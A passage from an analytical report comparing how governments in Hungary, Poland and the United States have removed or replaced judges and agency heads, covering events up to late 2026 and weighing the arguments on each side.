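András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had publicly criticised the retirement law and other changes to the courts. A transitional provision of the new constitution ended his term three and a half years early, at the start of 2012, when the Supreme Court became the Kúria. In 2016, after his full term would have ended, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Baka v. Hungary* that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression by dismissing him for his criticism.

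In November 2013 the government did the opposite with the Constitutional Court, proposing to abolish the age limit of 70, including for judges already in office. Parliament agreed. The three groups calculated that the change would extend the terms of five judges, all of whom Fidesz had appointed. Together the five stood to gain about 29 years. Dienes-Oehm, for example, could stay until September 2023 instead of leaving in January 2015.

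The government gave no reasons for the proposal, and it is hard to think of one for letting Constitutional Court judges serve past 70 that fits with making ordinary judges retire at 62. Seven months earlier, the old limit had removed Holló and opened the seat that gave Fidesz its majority. Of the examples in this report, this is the clearest case of what Sobreira calls court-hoarding, because the judges who stayed were the government's own.

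### Tisza's amendment

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that the result closely matched Fidesz's previous victory. Tisza won about 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, and in 2022 Fidesz won about 68% with the same share. A two-thirds requirement is supposed to force parties to agree, but in Hungary it doesn't if one party can win two-thirds of the seats with little more than half of the vote.

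Magyar had promised to replace the officials whom Fidesz had put in charge of independent institutions, starting with Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok. In June Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could use a constitutional amendment to end an official's term. Seven of the judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and the court's president, Péter Polt, took the case off the agenda.

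The government published its draft of the 17th Amendment on 22 June. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting the vote (Šaravanja, 2026, *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*). Five days later Sulyok signed the amendment, which ended his own term the day after it took effect. It also restored the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, again including those already in office. Polt, who had once been chief prosecutor, and three other judges lost their seats on 1 September.

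The summary in CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) shows that the amendment also reversed most of Fidesz's other changes to the court. It kept the nomination rule and the four extra seats, which had done the most to give Fidesz its majority on the court.

| Rule | Before 2010 | Under Fidesz | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination of judges | needs opposition support | governing majority alone | governing majority alone |
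| Seats | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Term | 9 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| Age limit | 70 | none from 2013 | 70 |
| Choice of court president | the judges | parliament | the judges |
| Review of budget and tax laws | full | restricted while debt is high | full |

A fifth judge, Csaba Hende, lost his seat less directly. The amendment barred anyone who had served 12 years in parliament from standing again, and under the new rules anyone barred from standing could not be a constitutional judge either (Kovács, 2026, *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*). Hende, a former Fidesz defence minister, had sat in parliament from 2002 to 2025. When the draft appeared, the press had expected him to stay (for example, Windisch, 2026, *Polt Péterrel együtt négy alkotmánybírót cserél le egy csapásra a Tisza*).

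Népszava's *Egy NER-káder bukása* (2026) reports that Fidesz had loosened the court's requirement for legal experience in 2024 so that Hende's years in politics would count. That change seems to have been meant to get him onto the court, and he lost his seat when the next majority changed the qualifications again.

### The court declines to save its own members

Fidesz asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the amendment, including the age limit. The court rejected this challenge and related ones in four decisions in August. At the time, 14 of its 15 judges had joined while Fidesz governed.

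The dispute was over whether the court may examine what a constitutional amendment says or only how parliament passed it. Tímea Drinóczi, a constitutional scholar, traces the history in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026). In December 2012, before Fidesz had a majority on the court, the judges annulled parts of the transitional provisions. Parliament had declared these provisions part of the constitution, but the court held that the declaration did not settle whether they were. Fidesz responded in March 2013 with an amendment that moved many of the provisions into the constitution itself and limited the court to checking procedure. The court accepted that limit in May 2013, a month after Juhász's election.

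In 2026 the majority applied the same limit to Tisza's amendment, so a restriction Fidesz had imposed to protect its own constitutional changes now protected those of its opponents. Polt dissented because he wanted the court first to decide whether the contested provisions were real constitutional rules, which was close to the reasoning the court had used against Fidesz in 2012. Another dissenter, Attila Horváth, looked for limits on parliament's power in Hungary's historical constitution, including the medieval doctrine of the Holy Crown.

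Several judges in the majority disliked the amendment but thought they had no power to stop it. András Patyi wrote that he had doubts about parts of it as a scholar but lacked jurisdiction as a judge. Balázs Schanda criticised the treatment of sitting constitutional judges, and Ildikó Marosi Hörcherné compared the speed of Tisza's amendments with that of Fidesz's in 2011. Drinóczi, on Verfassungsblog, faults such comparisons for ignoring the difference between building an illiberal system and dismantling one. The difference matters politically, but it is a poor basis for jurisdiction, because a court that reviewed amendments only when it distrusted the majority's aims would have to decide each time which party was the democratic one.

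In these rulings, judges whom Fidesz had put on the court let its opponents remove their colleagues, which does not fit the simplest idea of a captured court. The judges may have acted out of conviction. They may also have been cautious, because those under 70 still had their seats and parliament could amend the constitution again.

### Six new judges

Tisza filled Hende's seat before the August rulings. Hende had filed a constitutional complaint about his removal, but on 27 July parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a former dean of Budapest's ELTE law school, to succeed him. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reports that critics compared the hurried procedure with Orbán's methods.

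On 15 September parliament elected five more judges, each by 137 votes to six. Four replaced the judges over 70, and the fifth was elected to succeed Ágnes Czine, whose 12-year term ended in November. Fidesz and the KDNP walked out before the vote, calling the process illegitimate. A smaller opposition party, Mi Hazánk, stayed and proposed its own five candidates, but the parliamentary committee supported none of them, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026).

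Tisza had therefore chosen six of the 15 judges, two short of a majority. infoGyőr's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke* (2026) reports that in early November the judges elected Sonnevend president for three years. Unless several members stayed away, he needed votes from some judges who had joined the court under Fidesz. If parliament had still chosen the president, Tisza could have appointed him without those votes.

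The new judges are academics, senior judges and Miklós Ligeti, the legal director of Transparency International in Hungary. Their backgrounds are less political than those of some Fidesz choices, who included former ministers and members of parliament. But Ligeti told the committee that the existing court was captured, and another nominee, the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski, had published a defence of Sulyok's removal two months earlier. Chronowski said at her hearing that she would see it as a sign of success if the court struck down one of the new parliament's laws, though her votes on Tisza's laws will be better evidence of her independence.

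### Restoring a rule or choosing a court

In the explanatory note to the amendment, quoted in Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026), the government points out that the age limit had applied from the court's creation until 2013 and argues that Fidesz abolished it with the hidden aim of keeping its own appointees in place. On this view, the amendment took away an advantage that Fidesz should never have had. Gergely Gulyás, then leader of Fidesz's parliamentary group, called the amendment a "beheading" of the court.

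The history is accurate, but it justifies the age limit better than its start date. Parliament could have applied the limit only to future judges. Instead it gave four sitting judges about seven weeks' notice. The 2012 retirement law, which the court had condemned as too sudden, gave the first group of judges six months. The two cases differ because the 2012 law ended the careers of hundreds of professional judges, while the amendment affected four people whom politicians had chosen. Even so, both governments used age to remove judges they objected to for other reasons.

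The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had opposed Fidesz's changes from the beginning, made a better-developed argument. Its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) holds that tenure matters only as a means of protecting the rule of law, so a new majority may remove officials who have persistently failed to act as a check and have lost public confidence as a result. In the Committee's view, the majority must give clear public reasons, consult widely, avoid disproportionate harm to the people it removes, and have their successors chosen by a procedure that guarantees independence.

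The draft did badly by these standards. The government allowed five days for comments, although the committee read Hungarian law as requiring at least eight, and the note to the draft gave no reasons for removing the constitutional judges. The final version did better on giving reasons, but the government kept Fidesz's procedure for choosing successors. That is the most serious objection to the amendment, because the next party to win a two-thirds majority can do the same.

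The committee also thought that the government had removed the wrong judges. It objected to how Fidesz had chosen judges, not to their age. It proposed ending the terms of every judge whom a single party had nominated without meaningful opposition involvement, and letting them stand again. This criterion is fairer because it applies to everyone chosen in the same way and requires nobody to grade individual judges' rulings. But without new appointment rules, the proposal would have been more dangerous than the government's removals, because it would have opened many more seats to a parliament that Tisza controlled. The committee therefore made it conditional on rules that would give the opposition a real part in choosing the successors.

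The committee was harsher about the limit on parliamentary terms. Tisza was a new party, so for the time being the limit would mostly disqualify its opponents. The committee found no connection between the limit and restoring the rule of law, and suspected a purely political motive.

The amendment treated the ordinary courts differently. It kept the president of the Kúria, András Varga Zs., in office and left it to judges to begin a procedure to recall him. Fidesz had installed him through a law written for him, despite the objections of the national judicial council. Letting judges take the first step keeps it away from politicians, which would be an advantage in a healthy system. But the Helsinki Committee feared that the procedure would fail because judges who had spent years under pressure would be reluctant to sign a petition against a superior who might survive it. It wanted parliament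 to end his term itself when a new president was elected under better rules.

### The dispute over Sulyok

Sulyok's removal was the most openly personal part of the amendment, since it named his office and the day he had to leave it. Sulyok objected that the constitution already had an impeachment procedure, which required proof that a president had intentionally broken the law. He argued that the government wanted to avoid that procedure because it feared he would veto its laws or send them to the Constitutional Court. The Helsinki Committee answered that the Constitutional Court would have decided the impeachment and could not be relied on to do so independently. By filling the court, Fidesz had also made it harder to remove other officials through the normal procedures.

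Chronowski made the fuller case for removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). In 2025 Sulyok had signed, without comment, a constitutional amendment that allowed ministers to suspend some dual nationals' citizenship and prepared the way for a ban on Budapest Pride. Chronowski concluded that he began to defend constitutional limits only when his own job was at risk. She also noted that parliament remained free to elect him again, although this meant little with Tisza holding two-thirds of the seats.

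Her precedents are weaker. Chronowski pointed out that the constitution already contained provisions ending particular officials' terms, including those of Baka and the data protection commissioner, but European courts had ruled against Hungary in both cases. She acknowledged this and argued that the earlier dismissals had undermined the rule of law, whereas Sulyok's would help to restore it. By that argument, whether a removal is justified depends on its purpose, and any government can claim a good one. The Helsinki Committee also accepted Sulyok's removal, but it asked for a written list of what he had done wrong, partly to make it harder for a later majority to cite his case as a precedent.

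Sulyok had also asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, for an opinion. The commission planned to answer urgently but then postponed the matter to October. Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the government meanwhile added questions about the new constitution it intends to write. The commission is now due to adopt its opinion at its session on 11 and 12 December, almost five months after Sulyok left office.

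## Poland: disputed seats and a captured nominating council, 2015–2026

In October 2015 the right-wing Law and Justice party (PiS) won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. Andrzej Duda, whom PiS had backed, had become president that August. The party could pass any ordinary law, but it was far short of the two-thirds majority that had let Fidesz rewrite Hungary's constitution. PiS worked around Poland's constitution instead, and as a result Poles have argued for 11 years over who is lawfully a judge.

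### Ten judges for five seats

The Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges, whom the Sejm elects for single nine-year terms. Five of those terms were due to end in late 2015, three on 6 November, while the outgoing Sejm was still in office, and two in December, after its term had ended on 11 November. On 8 October, 17 days before the parliamentary election, the outgoing Sejm, led by the centrist Civic Platform, filled all five seats under a law it had passed in June.

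Duda did not swear in any of the five. By statute, a new judge must take an oath before the president, so his inaction kept the seats open until PiS could fill them. In late November the new Sejm declared the October elections void, and on 2 December it elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them shortly after midnight. Later that day the Tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had lawfully filled the three November seats but not the two December ones, and that the president had to swear in the three lawfully elected judges immediately.

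| Seats | Elected in October | Elected in December | Lawful choice, according to the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, vacant from 6 November | Hauser, Jakubecki, Ślebzak | Cioch, Morawski, Muszyński | October |
| Two, vacant from 2 and 8 December | Sitek, Sokala | Pszczółkowski, Przyłębska | December |

Duda never swore in Hauser, Jakubecki or Ślebzak. Poles call the three PiS choices who took their seats *dublerzy*, or understudies.

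Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, sets out PiS's defence that it was correcting a losing side's attempt to entrench itself, and that the Tribunal had no jurisdiction over the election of particular judges. The first argument was partly justified, because parliaments led by Civic Platform would have chosen 14 of the 15 judges if all five October judges had taken their seats. The second also has some support, because in January 2016 the Tribunal declined to review the Sejm's resolutions on the elections, on the grounds that they were not laws.

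Civic Platform had been in power for eight years, long enough for a party to lawfully fill about 13 of the Tribunal's 15 nine-year seats. The Tribunal had ruled that PiS could fill the two seats that Civic Platform had filled too early. PiS also took the other three disputed seats, and its appointees held eight of the 15 seats by February 2017. Without those three, PiS would not have reached a majority until December 2019, after the next election.

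### Quorums and unpublished judgments

The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, refused to assign cases to the understudies, which left him with 12 judges. In December 2015 PiS passed a law that raised the quorum for a full bench from nine judges to 13. The Tribunal could then hear major cases only if Rzepliński admitted at least one understudy.

The same law required a two-thirds majority for full-bench rulings. On a bench of 15, that meant ten votes, exactly the number of judges left from before the dispute. If all three understudies had sat, PiS would have needed only one more appointee to keep any law from being struck down, and the next vacancy was due in April. The law also required the Tribunal to hear cases in the order they arrived, so challenges to the new government's laws would have had to wait behind the backlog.

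In March 2016 the 12 judges struck the law down without following its procedure. PiS objected that a court could not exempt itself from a statute in force. The Tribunal answered that it could not apply the rules whose constitutionality it was judging. The Tribunal had the better argument, since otherwise a parliament could protect any law by including a quorum that the court could not meet.

Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the judgment. Under the constitution, the Tribunal's rulings take effect when they appear in the official journal, which the government runs. Szydło could therefore block a ruling without removing any judge. In August, her government also refused to publish a judgment against a replacement law.

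Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. The constitution lets Poland's president choose the head of the Tribunal from candidates its judges propose. A new law allowed Duda to name an acting head first, and he named Julia Przyłębska, one of the two lawful December appointees. She admitted the understudies and immediately called a vote on candidates. Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026) reports that only six judges took part and that she refused to change the date. Three of the six were understudies. Duda appointed her the next day.

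By early 2022 PiS majorities had elected every judge on the Tribunal. In October 2020 the Tribunal struck down the provision that allowed abortion in cases of severe foetal defects, the basis of nearly all legal abortions in Poland. PiS politicians had wanted to ban these abortions for years but had not got a ban through parliament.

### The council that nominates judges

The National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges to the ordinary, administrative and military courts and to the Supreme Court, and Poland's president appoints them. It has 25 members: 15 judges, six members of parliament, the justice minister, one person named by the president, and the heads of the two highest courts. Judges used to elect the 15 judicial members. In December 2017 parliament gave that choice to the Sejm and ended the sitting judicial members' terms early. The change raised the number of members who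 were politicians or were chosen by them from eight to 23.

The Tribunal had helped prepare this by ruling in June 2017 that the council members' separately running terms were unconstitutional, which gave PiS a legal reason to end them all at once. Duda vetoed the first version of the law in July, after large street protests. He then proposed a version that required three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm but allowed an absolute majority if that failed, much as in Venezuela's 2004 law. Most judges boycotted the process, and only 18 of the country's roughly 10,000 judges stood for the 15 places.

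A Tribunal judge has one of 15 votes and serves for nine years. The council filled several hundred posts a year with judges who could stay until they retired, in many cases for three decades. It also decided on promotions, which gave judges appointed long before 2018 a reason to stay on good terms with its members. Most estimates put the number of its nominees serving in 2025 at about 3,000, nearly a third of the judiciary. A later majority can wait for a hostile Tribunal judge's term to end, but waiting for the council's nominees to retire would take a generation.

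PiS argued that judges had become a self-selecting "caste". Judges chose most of the council, the council chose new judges, and voters could influence neither. Slow courts made this argument popular, and Madison had the same worry about self-appointed bodies. The constitution says that 15 of the council's members must be judges but does not say who elects them, and Spain's parliament elects the judges on its own council.

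The comparison with Spain is limited because Spain requires a three-fifths majority, with no fallback to a smaller one. Its main parties therefore have to agree, although they once took more than five years to do so. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that parliament may elect a council's judicial members, but that a national court should also consider whether parliament cut short the previous members' terms, how it chose the new members and how independently they then behaved.

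### Retirement at 65

Another law passed in December 2017 lowered the retirement age on the Supreme Court from 70 to 65, for sitting judges as well as new ones. PiS said this brought judges into line with the general pension age, the same argument Fidesz had made in Hungary. The law affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, although the constitution gave her a six-year term that ran until 2020. Judges could ask Duda for permission to stay, but the law gave him no criteria for deciding and allowed no appeal.

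The government was also increasing the number of seats to 120. Filling only the 48 vacant seats would have left the new judges outnumbered by the 72 already sitting. Removing 27 of the sitting judges as well would have let new appointees hold 75 seats, a majority.

The law took effect in July 2018, but Gersdorf kept coming to work. The European Commission sued, and in October the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to reinstate the judges while the case continued. In November parliament passed a law that restored the judges and treated their service as uninterrupted. The final judgment, in June 2019, held that Poland had violated the principle that judges are irremovable.

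The interim order came within four months, before the government had replaced most of the judges it had removed, whereas the rulings in Hungary had come too late to prevent such replacements.

PiS still got much of what it wanted, because the council kept nominating judges to vacant seats. When Gersdorf's term ended in 2020, the Supreme Court's judges sent Duda five candidates to succeed her. Włodzimierz Wróbel had received 50 votes and Małgorzata Manowska 25, but Duda chose Manowska, as the constitution allowed.

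### Three thousand doubtful appointments

If politicians unlawfully controlled the council, its nominees may not be judges. Courts have disagreed on this, largely according to when their members joined. In January 2020 the Supreme Court's longer-serving judges resolved that any panel including one of the court's new members was unlawful, and that lower-court judges had to be assessed individually. The Constitutional Tribunal annulled the resolution in April. PiS had meanwhile passed a law that let disciplinary bodies punish judges for questioning a colleague's status.

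The European Court of Human Rights holds that people are entitled to a "tribunal established by law". In 2021 it ruled that a Constitutional Tribunal panel did not meet this standard because it included a judge elected to a seat that was already filled. It ruled the same year that a new disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court also failed the standard. These rulings protect the people who bring the cases, but they are hard to apply to a whole country. The 3,000 judges appointed through the captured council have granted divorces, sent people to prison and settled inheritances. Treating all their judgments as void would harm many people who had no part in the dispute.

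Letting every appointment stand would teach the next government that capturing the council works. In 2024 the Venice Commission advised Poland against using a statute to remove all the judges appointed through that council at once, and said the judges needed some form of assessment that they could challenge in court. The justice ministry's plans have therefore grouped them by how they got their posts. Graduates who came straight from judicial training would stay, because they had no other way into the profession. Judges who had accepted promotion would return to their old courts, and lawyers who had come from other professions would leave. This division is sensible because it reflects how much choice each person had, but it also means moving hundreds of judges by a general rule.

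The problem also affects the presidency. A Supreme Court chamber made up of the new council's nominees confirmed the 2025 presidential election, which Karol Nawrocki won with PiS's support. Donald Tusk's government accepted the result, although it denies that the chamber is a lawful court.

### Restoration without the president

Tusk had become prime minister in December 2023, leading a coalition with 248 seats in the Sejm. Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the votes cast, or 276 if every member votes. Tisza could amend Hungary's constitution by itself, but Tusk needed his bills signed by a president whom his opponents had backed, first Duda and then, from August 2025, Nawrocki.

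In 2024 the coalition passed bills to let judges elect the council's judicial members again and to overhaul the Tribunal. Duda sent them to the Tribunal for review instead of signing them, which blocked them as effectively as a veto and left the Tribunal to rule on its own overhaul. His successor, Nawrocki, refused in November 2025 to promote 46 judges, accusing them of having questioned the constitutional order.

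The government meanwhile refused to recognise the Tribunal. It did not publish the Tribunal's judgments or fill its empty seats. According to Szczerbiak, the government argued that the understudies, their successors and the flawed choice of two Tribunal presidents had "contaminated" the whole body, and that European courts had confirmed this. PiS replied that a government may not pick which rulings to obey.

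Szydło had also withheld judgments from publication, but those judgments came from judges whose appointments nobody seriously disputed, so the two refusals are not equivalent. Even so, both governments decided for themselves whether a court's ruling counted. Leaving the seats empty also hurt the coalition, because until 2026 every judge still on the Tribunal was one PiS had chosen.

### Nawrocki refuses the oath

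In March 2026 the Sejm elected six judges to the Tribunal, and by September it had elected two more. According to Notes From Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026), Nawrocki refused to swear in four of the first six, citing legal doubts about their election. He swore in the other two, although the Sejm had elected all six in the same month. PiS says the coalition broke the rules by waiting so long to fill some of the vacancies.

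The four judges held their own ceremony in parliament in April. They swore the oath using the statute's phrase, *wobec prezydenta*, and sent the documents to the president's office. The phrase usually means "before the president", but *wobec* can also mean "towards". Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, describes the oath as a largely ceremonial act that completes an election. PiS and Nawrocki maintain that the judges had to swear in the president's presence and gave up their seats by swearing elsewhere.

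The constitution gives the election of these judges to the Sejm alone and does not mention an oath. If the president may refuse an oath whenever he has doubts, he gains a veto that the constitution does not give him and that the Tribunal ruled against in December 2015. This is a strong reason to think that Nawrocki acted unlawfully. It is less clear whether the judges could then replace his part with their own ceremony. The statute provides no alternative, and a future Sejm majority could use the same method to install people whose election really was invalid.

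The Tribunal's president since 2024, Bogdan Święczkowski, sided with Nawrocki and would not let the four judges work. Święczkowski had been Poland's second most senior prosecutor under PiS. In September prosecutors charged two senior Tribunal officials over their part in keeping the new judges out. Święczkowski responded by opening proceedings against the three new judges who had been sworn in, which could have led to their removal.

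The coalition also weakened its own case by electing Maciej Berek to the Tribunal in September 2026. Berek had been a minister until August, and Tusk had called him his "right-hand man". The coalition's own 2024 overhaul would have barred anyone active in politics during the previous four years. Notes From Poland's *Prime minister’s “right-hand man” elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026) reports that some of the coalition's MPs publicly opposed him. Tusk answered that Berek's role had been technocratic and that he knew constitutional law well. Nawrocki refused to accept his oath too, which brought the number of judges waiting to five.

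### 30 October 2026

By October the Sejm had chosen eight people for the court, where seven judges remained from the PiS years. The eight would be a majority if all of them could sit, but five had not taken the oath before the president. If those five were not judges, the judges from the PiS years outnumbered the new ones seven to three.

On Friday 30 October, state security officers escorted a group of the new judges into the Tribunal's building. One of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, declared that the court's leadership was unable to do its job. She invoked a rule that puts the judge with the longest judicial experience in charge when the Tribunal's president cannot act, and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month. Święczkowski was out of Warsaw, and Nawrocki was on his way to Senegal. In Rzeczpospolita's *Kulisy wydarzeń w TK. „Wybraliśmy termin, który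 będzie najmniej dotkliwy”* (2026), Korwin-Piotrowska says the judges chose the time that would do the least social harm.

Notes From Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reports that Święczkowski's supporters then cut through the fence with a power tool, and that police stopped him from going in. He and the opposition called it a coup. Nawrocki ordered his plane to turn around and entered the building during the night.

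On 3 November Korwin-Piotrowska convened the judges' general assembly, which needs two-thirds of its members present. Ten of the 15 members had to attend, but only the eight new judges came. Her side excluded the two suspended men and Jarosław Wyrembak, the last judge in an understudy's seat. That left 12 members, so by that count eight were just enough. If only two of the three had been excluded, the assembly would have needed nine.

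The reasoning is circular. Korwin-Piotrowska could suspend Święczkowski only if she was a judge, and he had refused to treat her as one. The assembly had a quorum only if her suspensions were valid. PiS is poorly placed to complain about the number of judges, since six had been enough for Przyłębska's election in 2016, but that precedent does not make either vote lawful.

### Two claims to one tribunal

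Święczkowski and Sochański appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined jurisdiction on 6 November. Four days later, its chamber for professional responsibility reversed that decision and annulled both suspensions. The chamber reasoned that the Supreme Court could review Korwin-Piotrowska's orders because she had relied on the law governing ordinary courts (Rzeczpospolita, *Święczkowski i Sochański jednak nie zawieszeni?*, 2026). Korwin-Piotrowska replied that the ruling had no effect because only the Tribunal's own disciplinary court could review the orders.

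Supreme Court judges disagreed about the ruling. In Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski wróci na stanowisko prezesa TK?* (2026), Michał Laskowski says the court had no right to issue it, while Aleksander Stępkowski says the authorities should carry it out. Laskowski joined the Supreme Court before PiS took over the nominating council, and Stępkowski joined afterwards. Święczkowski and Sochański also asked the European Court of Human Rights for an interim order, which it refused.

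On 18 November the assembly announced that it had lifted both men's immunity from prosecution. Rzeczpospolita's *Areszt dla Święczkowskiego odrzucony. Korwin-Piotrowska ujawnia powody* (2026) lists three cases against Święczkowski. Two concern his time as a prosecutor. The third is about keeping the five elected judges from sitting, and includes an allegation that he used force against Berek on 14 October. The assembly refused to let prosecutors arrest him because they had not shown that an arrest was necessary. By 24 November prosecutors had received the resolutions, which allow them to bring charges.

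A disciplinary court of three Tribunal judges, drawn by lot, then suspended Święczkowski for 12 months on 26 November. His lawyer objected that two of the three had never taken the oath before the president, and argued that the third, Magdalena Bentkowska, would be judging her own case, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026). The objection to Bentkowska is separate from the oath dispute, because she belonged to the group of eight whose control of the court depended on the suspension.

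Święczkowski denies that he is suspended. When asked about a tribunal in exile like the one Venezuela's opposition had set up, he said that his side would hear cases only in the Tribunal's own building, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Trwa posiedzenie TK ws. przerwy w czynnościach prezesa Święczkowskiego. Nie stawił się* (2026). Wyrembak's name no longer appears on the Tribunal's list of judges, and the new leadership regards his seat as vacant. Rzeczpospolita's *Z listy sędziów TK zniknęło jedno nazwisko* (2026) reports that constitutional scholars disagree about whether his mandate has ended. If the Sejm fills the seat, the coalition will have chosen nine of the 15 judges.

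The new leadership has made one change that limits its own power. On 4 December the eight judges resolved that the Tribunal's president should assign cases in alphabetical order of judges and give specific reasons for any exception. This would make it much harder for a president to pick friendly panels, as long as later presidents follow it. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) also reports two competing counts of the backlog. Korwin-Piotrowska counts 1,171 pending cases, while Święczkowski says only about 300 await a decision and the rest are still in preliminary checks.

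Abortion may be one of the first big tests. Nawrocki has vetoed a return to the rules that applied before the 2020 ruling, and Tusk has said the Tribunal should therefore address the matter. A columnist in Rzeczpospolita objected that the government had started to treat the Tribunal as another stage of the legislature. PiS's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, said in November that he would accept a "reset" of the Tribunal only if a technical government chosen by the president replaced Tusk's.

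## United States: the president's power to dismiss agency heads

The governments of Venezuela, Hungary and Poland targeted the courts. In the United States, federal judges still hold their seats for life, and the recent dispute has been about officials inside the executive branch. Congress gave the leaders of dozens of agencies for-cause protection, so the president could dismiss them only for reasons set by statute, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 President Donald Trump began dismissing them without giving any such reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could do so, at least when the officials exercise executive power.

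The Constitution has detailed rules on appointment. Congress creates each office by law, and the Senate must consent to the president's choice for senior posts. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department choose "inferior officers", who answer to another official rather than directly to the president. The only method of dismissal in the text is impeachment, in which Congress removes an official for serious misconduct. Lawyers have to infer any other power to dismiss, and they have disagreed about it since 1789.

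### From the first Congress to 2021

The first Congress took up the question when it created the Department of Foreign Affairs. The draft bill said that the president could remove the head of the department. Some members of the House thought that the Senate had to consent to dismissals, as Hamilton had promised, and others thought that Congress could decide the matter as it liked. James Madison's group held that the Constitution already gave the power to the president. They worried that the draft's wording would make it look as if Congress were granting the power, so they persuaded the House to replace that wording with a clause about who would keep the department's records whenever the president removed its head.

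From 1867 to 1887, Congress required the Senate's consent for most dismissals, a rule it adopted after falling out with President Andrew Johnson. In 1887 it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways and allowed the president to dismiss its five members only for cause. Congress gave similar protection to the Federal Reserve in 1913 and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, in 1914.

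The Supreme Court's first major ruling on the subject, *Myers v. United States* (1926), concerned a postmaster in Portland, Oregon. President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed him without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote the opinion striking down the requirement. He went further than the case required, writing that a president responsible for carrying out the laws must be able to remove the people who do it for him.

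Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously made an exception. William Humphrey was a Republican FTC commissioner who had called the agency a "bureaucracy gone insane". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in a letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay. The Court upheld the for-cause rule because it considered the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", closer to that of a legislature or a court than an executive department. The ruling infuriated Roosevelt and may have contributed to his 1937 plan to enlarge the Court.

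The Court largely gave up this reasoning in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) but kept the result. The case concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior executive officials and whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The Court accepted that prosecution is executive work and asked instead whether the protection stopped the president from doing his own job. It ruled, by seven votes to one, that the protection did not. Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent became the best-known statement of unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it. Congress let the independent counsel law lapse in 1999, after both parties had tired of it.

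From 2010 a new majority moved towards Scalia's position, starting when it struck down a double layer of for-cause protection at an accounting regulator. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it held that Congress could not give such protection to the single director of a consumer finance agency, though Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by putting a commission in charge. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had less power over the public. President Joe Biden replaced its director the same day.

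### The dismissals of 2025

Four days after his second inauguration, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit federal departments and investigate misconduct in them. They had no for-cause protection, but the law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that Trump had broken this law. She did not reinstate anyone, because he could have given the notice and dismissed them again a month later.

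Trump also dismissed members of commissions and boards that Congress meant to be independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) counts dozens of these dismissals, and lawsuits by members of at least eight agencies. The best-known cases outside the FTC involved Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who say their agency dismissed them unlawfully.

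Several bodies then had too few members to make decisions:

| Body | Seats | Members needed to act | Members left in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | a majority of those in office | 2 |

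The merit board lost its quorum partly because a member retired. The merit board and the employment commission could act again in October 2025, and the labor board in December, after the Senate confirmed Trump's nominees. The merit board thus lacked a quorum for months while the government was dismissing large numbers of civil servants.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". That left two Republicans to run the agency, which kept working because its quorum depends on how many commissioners are in office. The law allows no party more than three of the five seats, but it does not reserve any for the other party.

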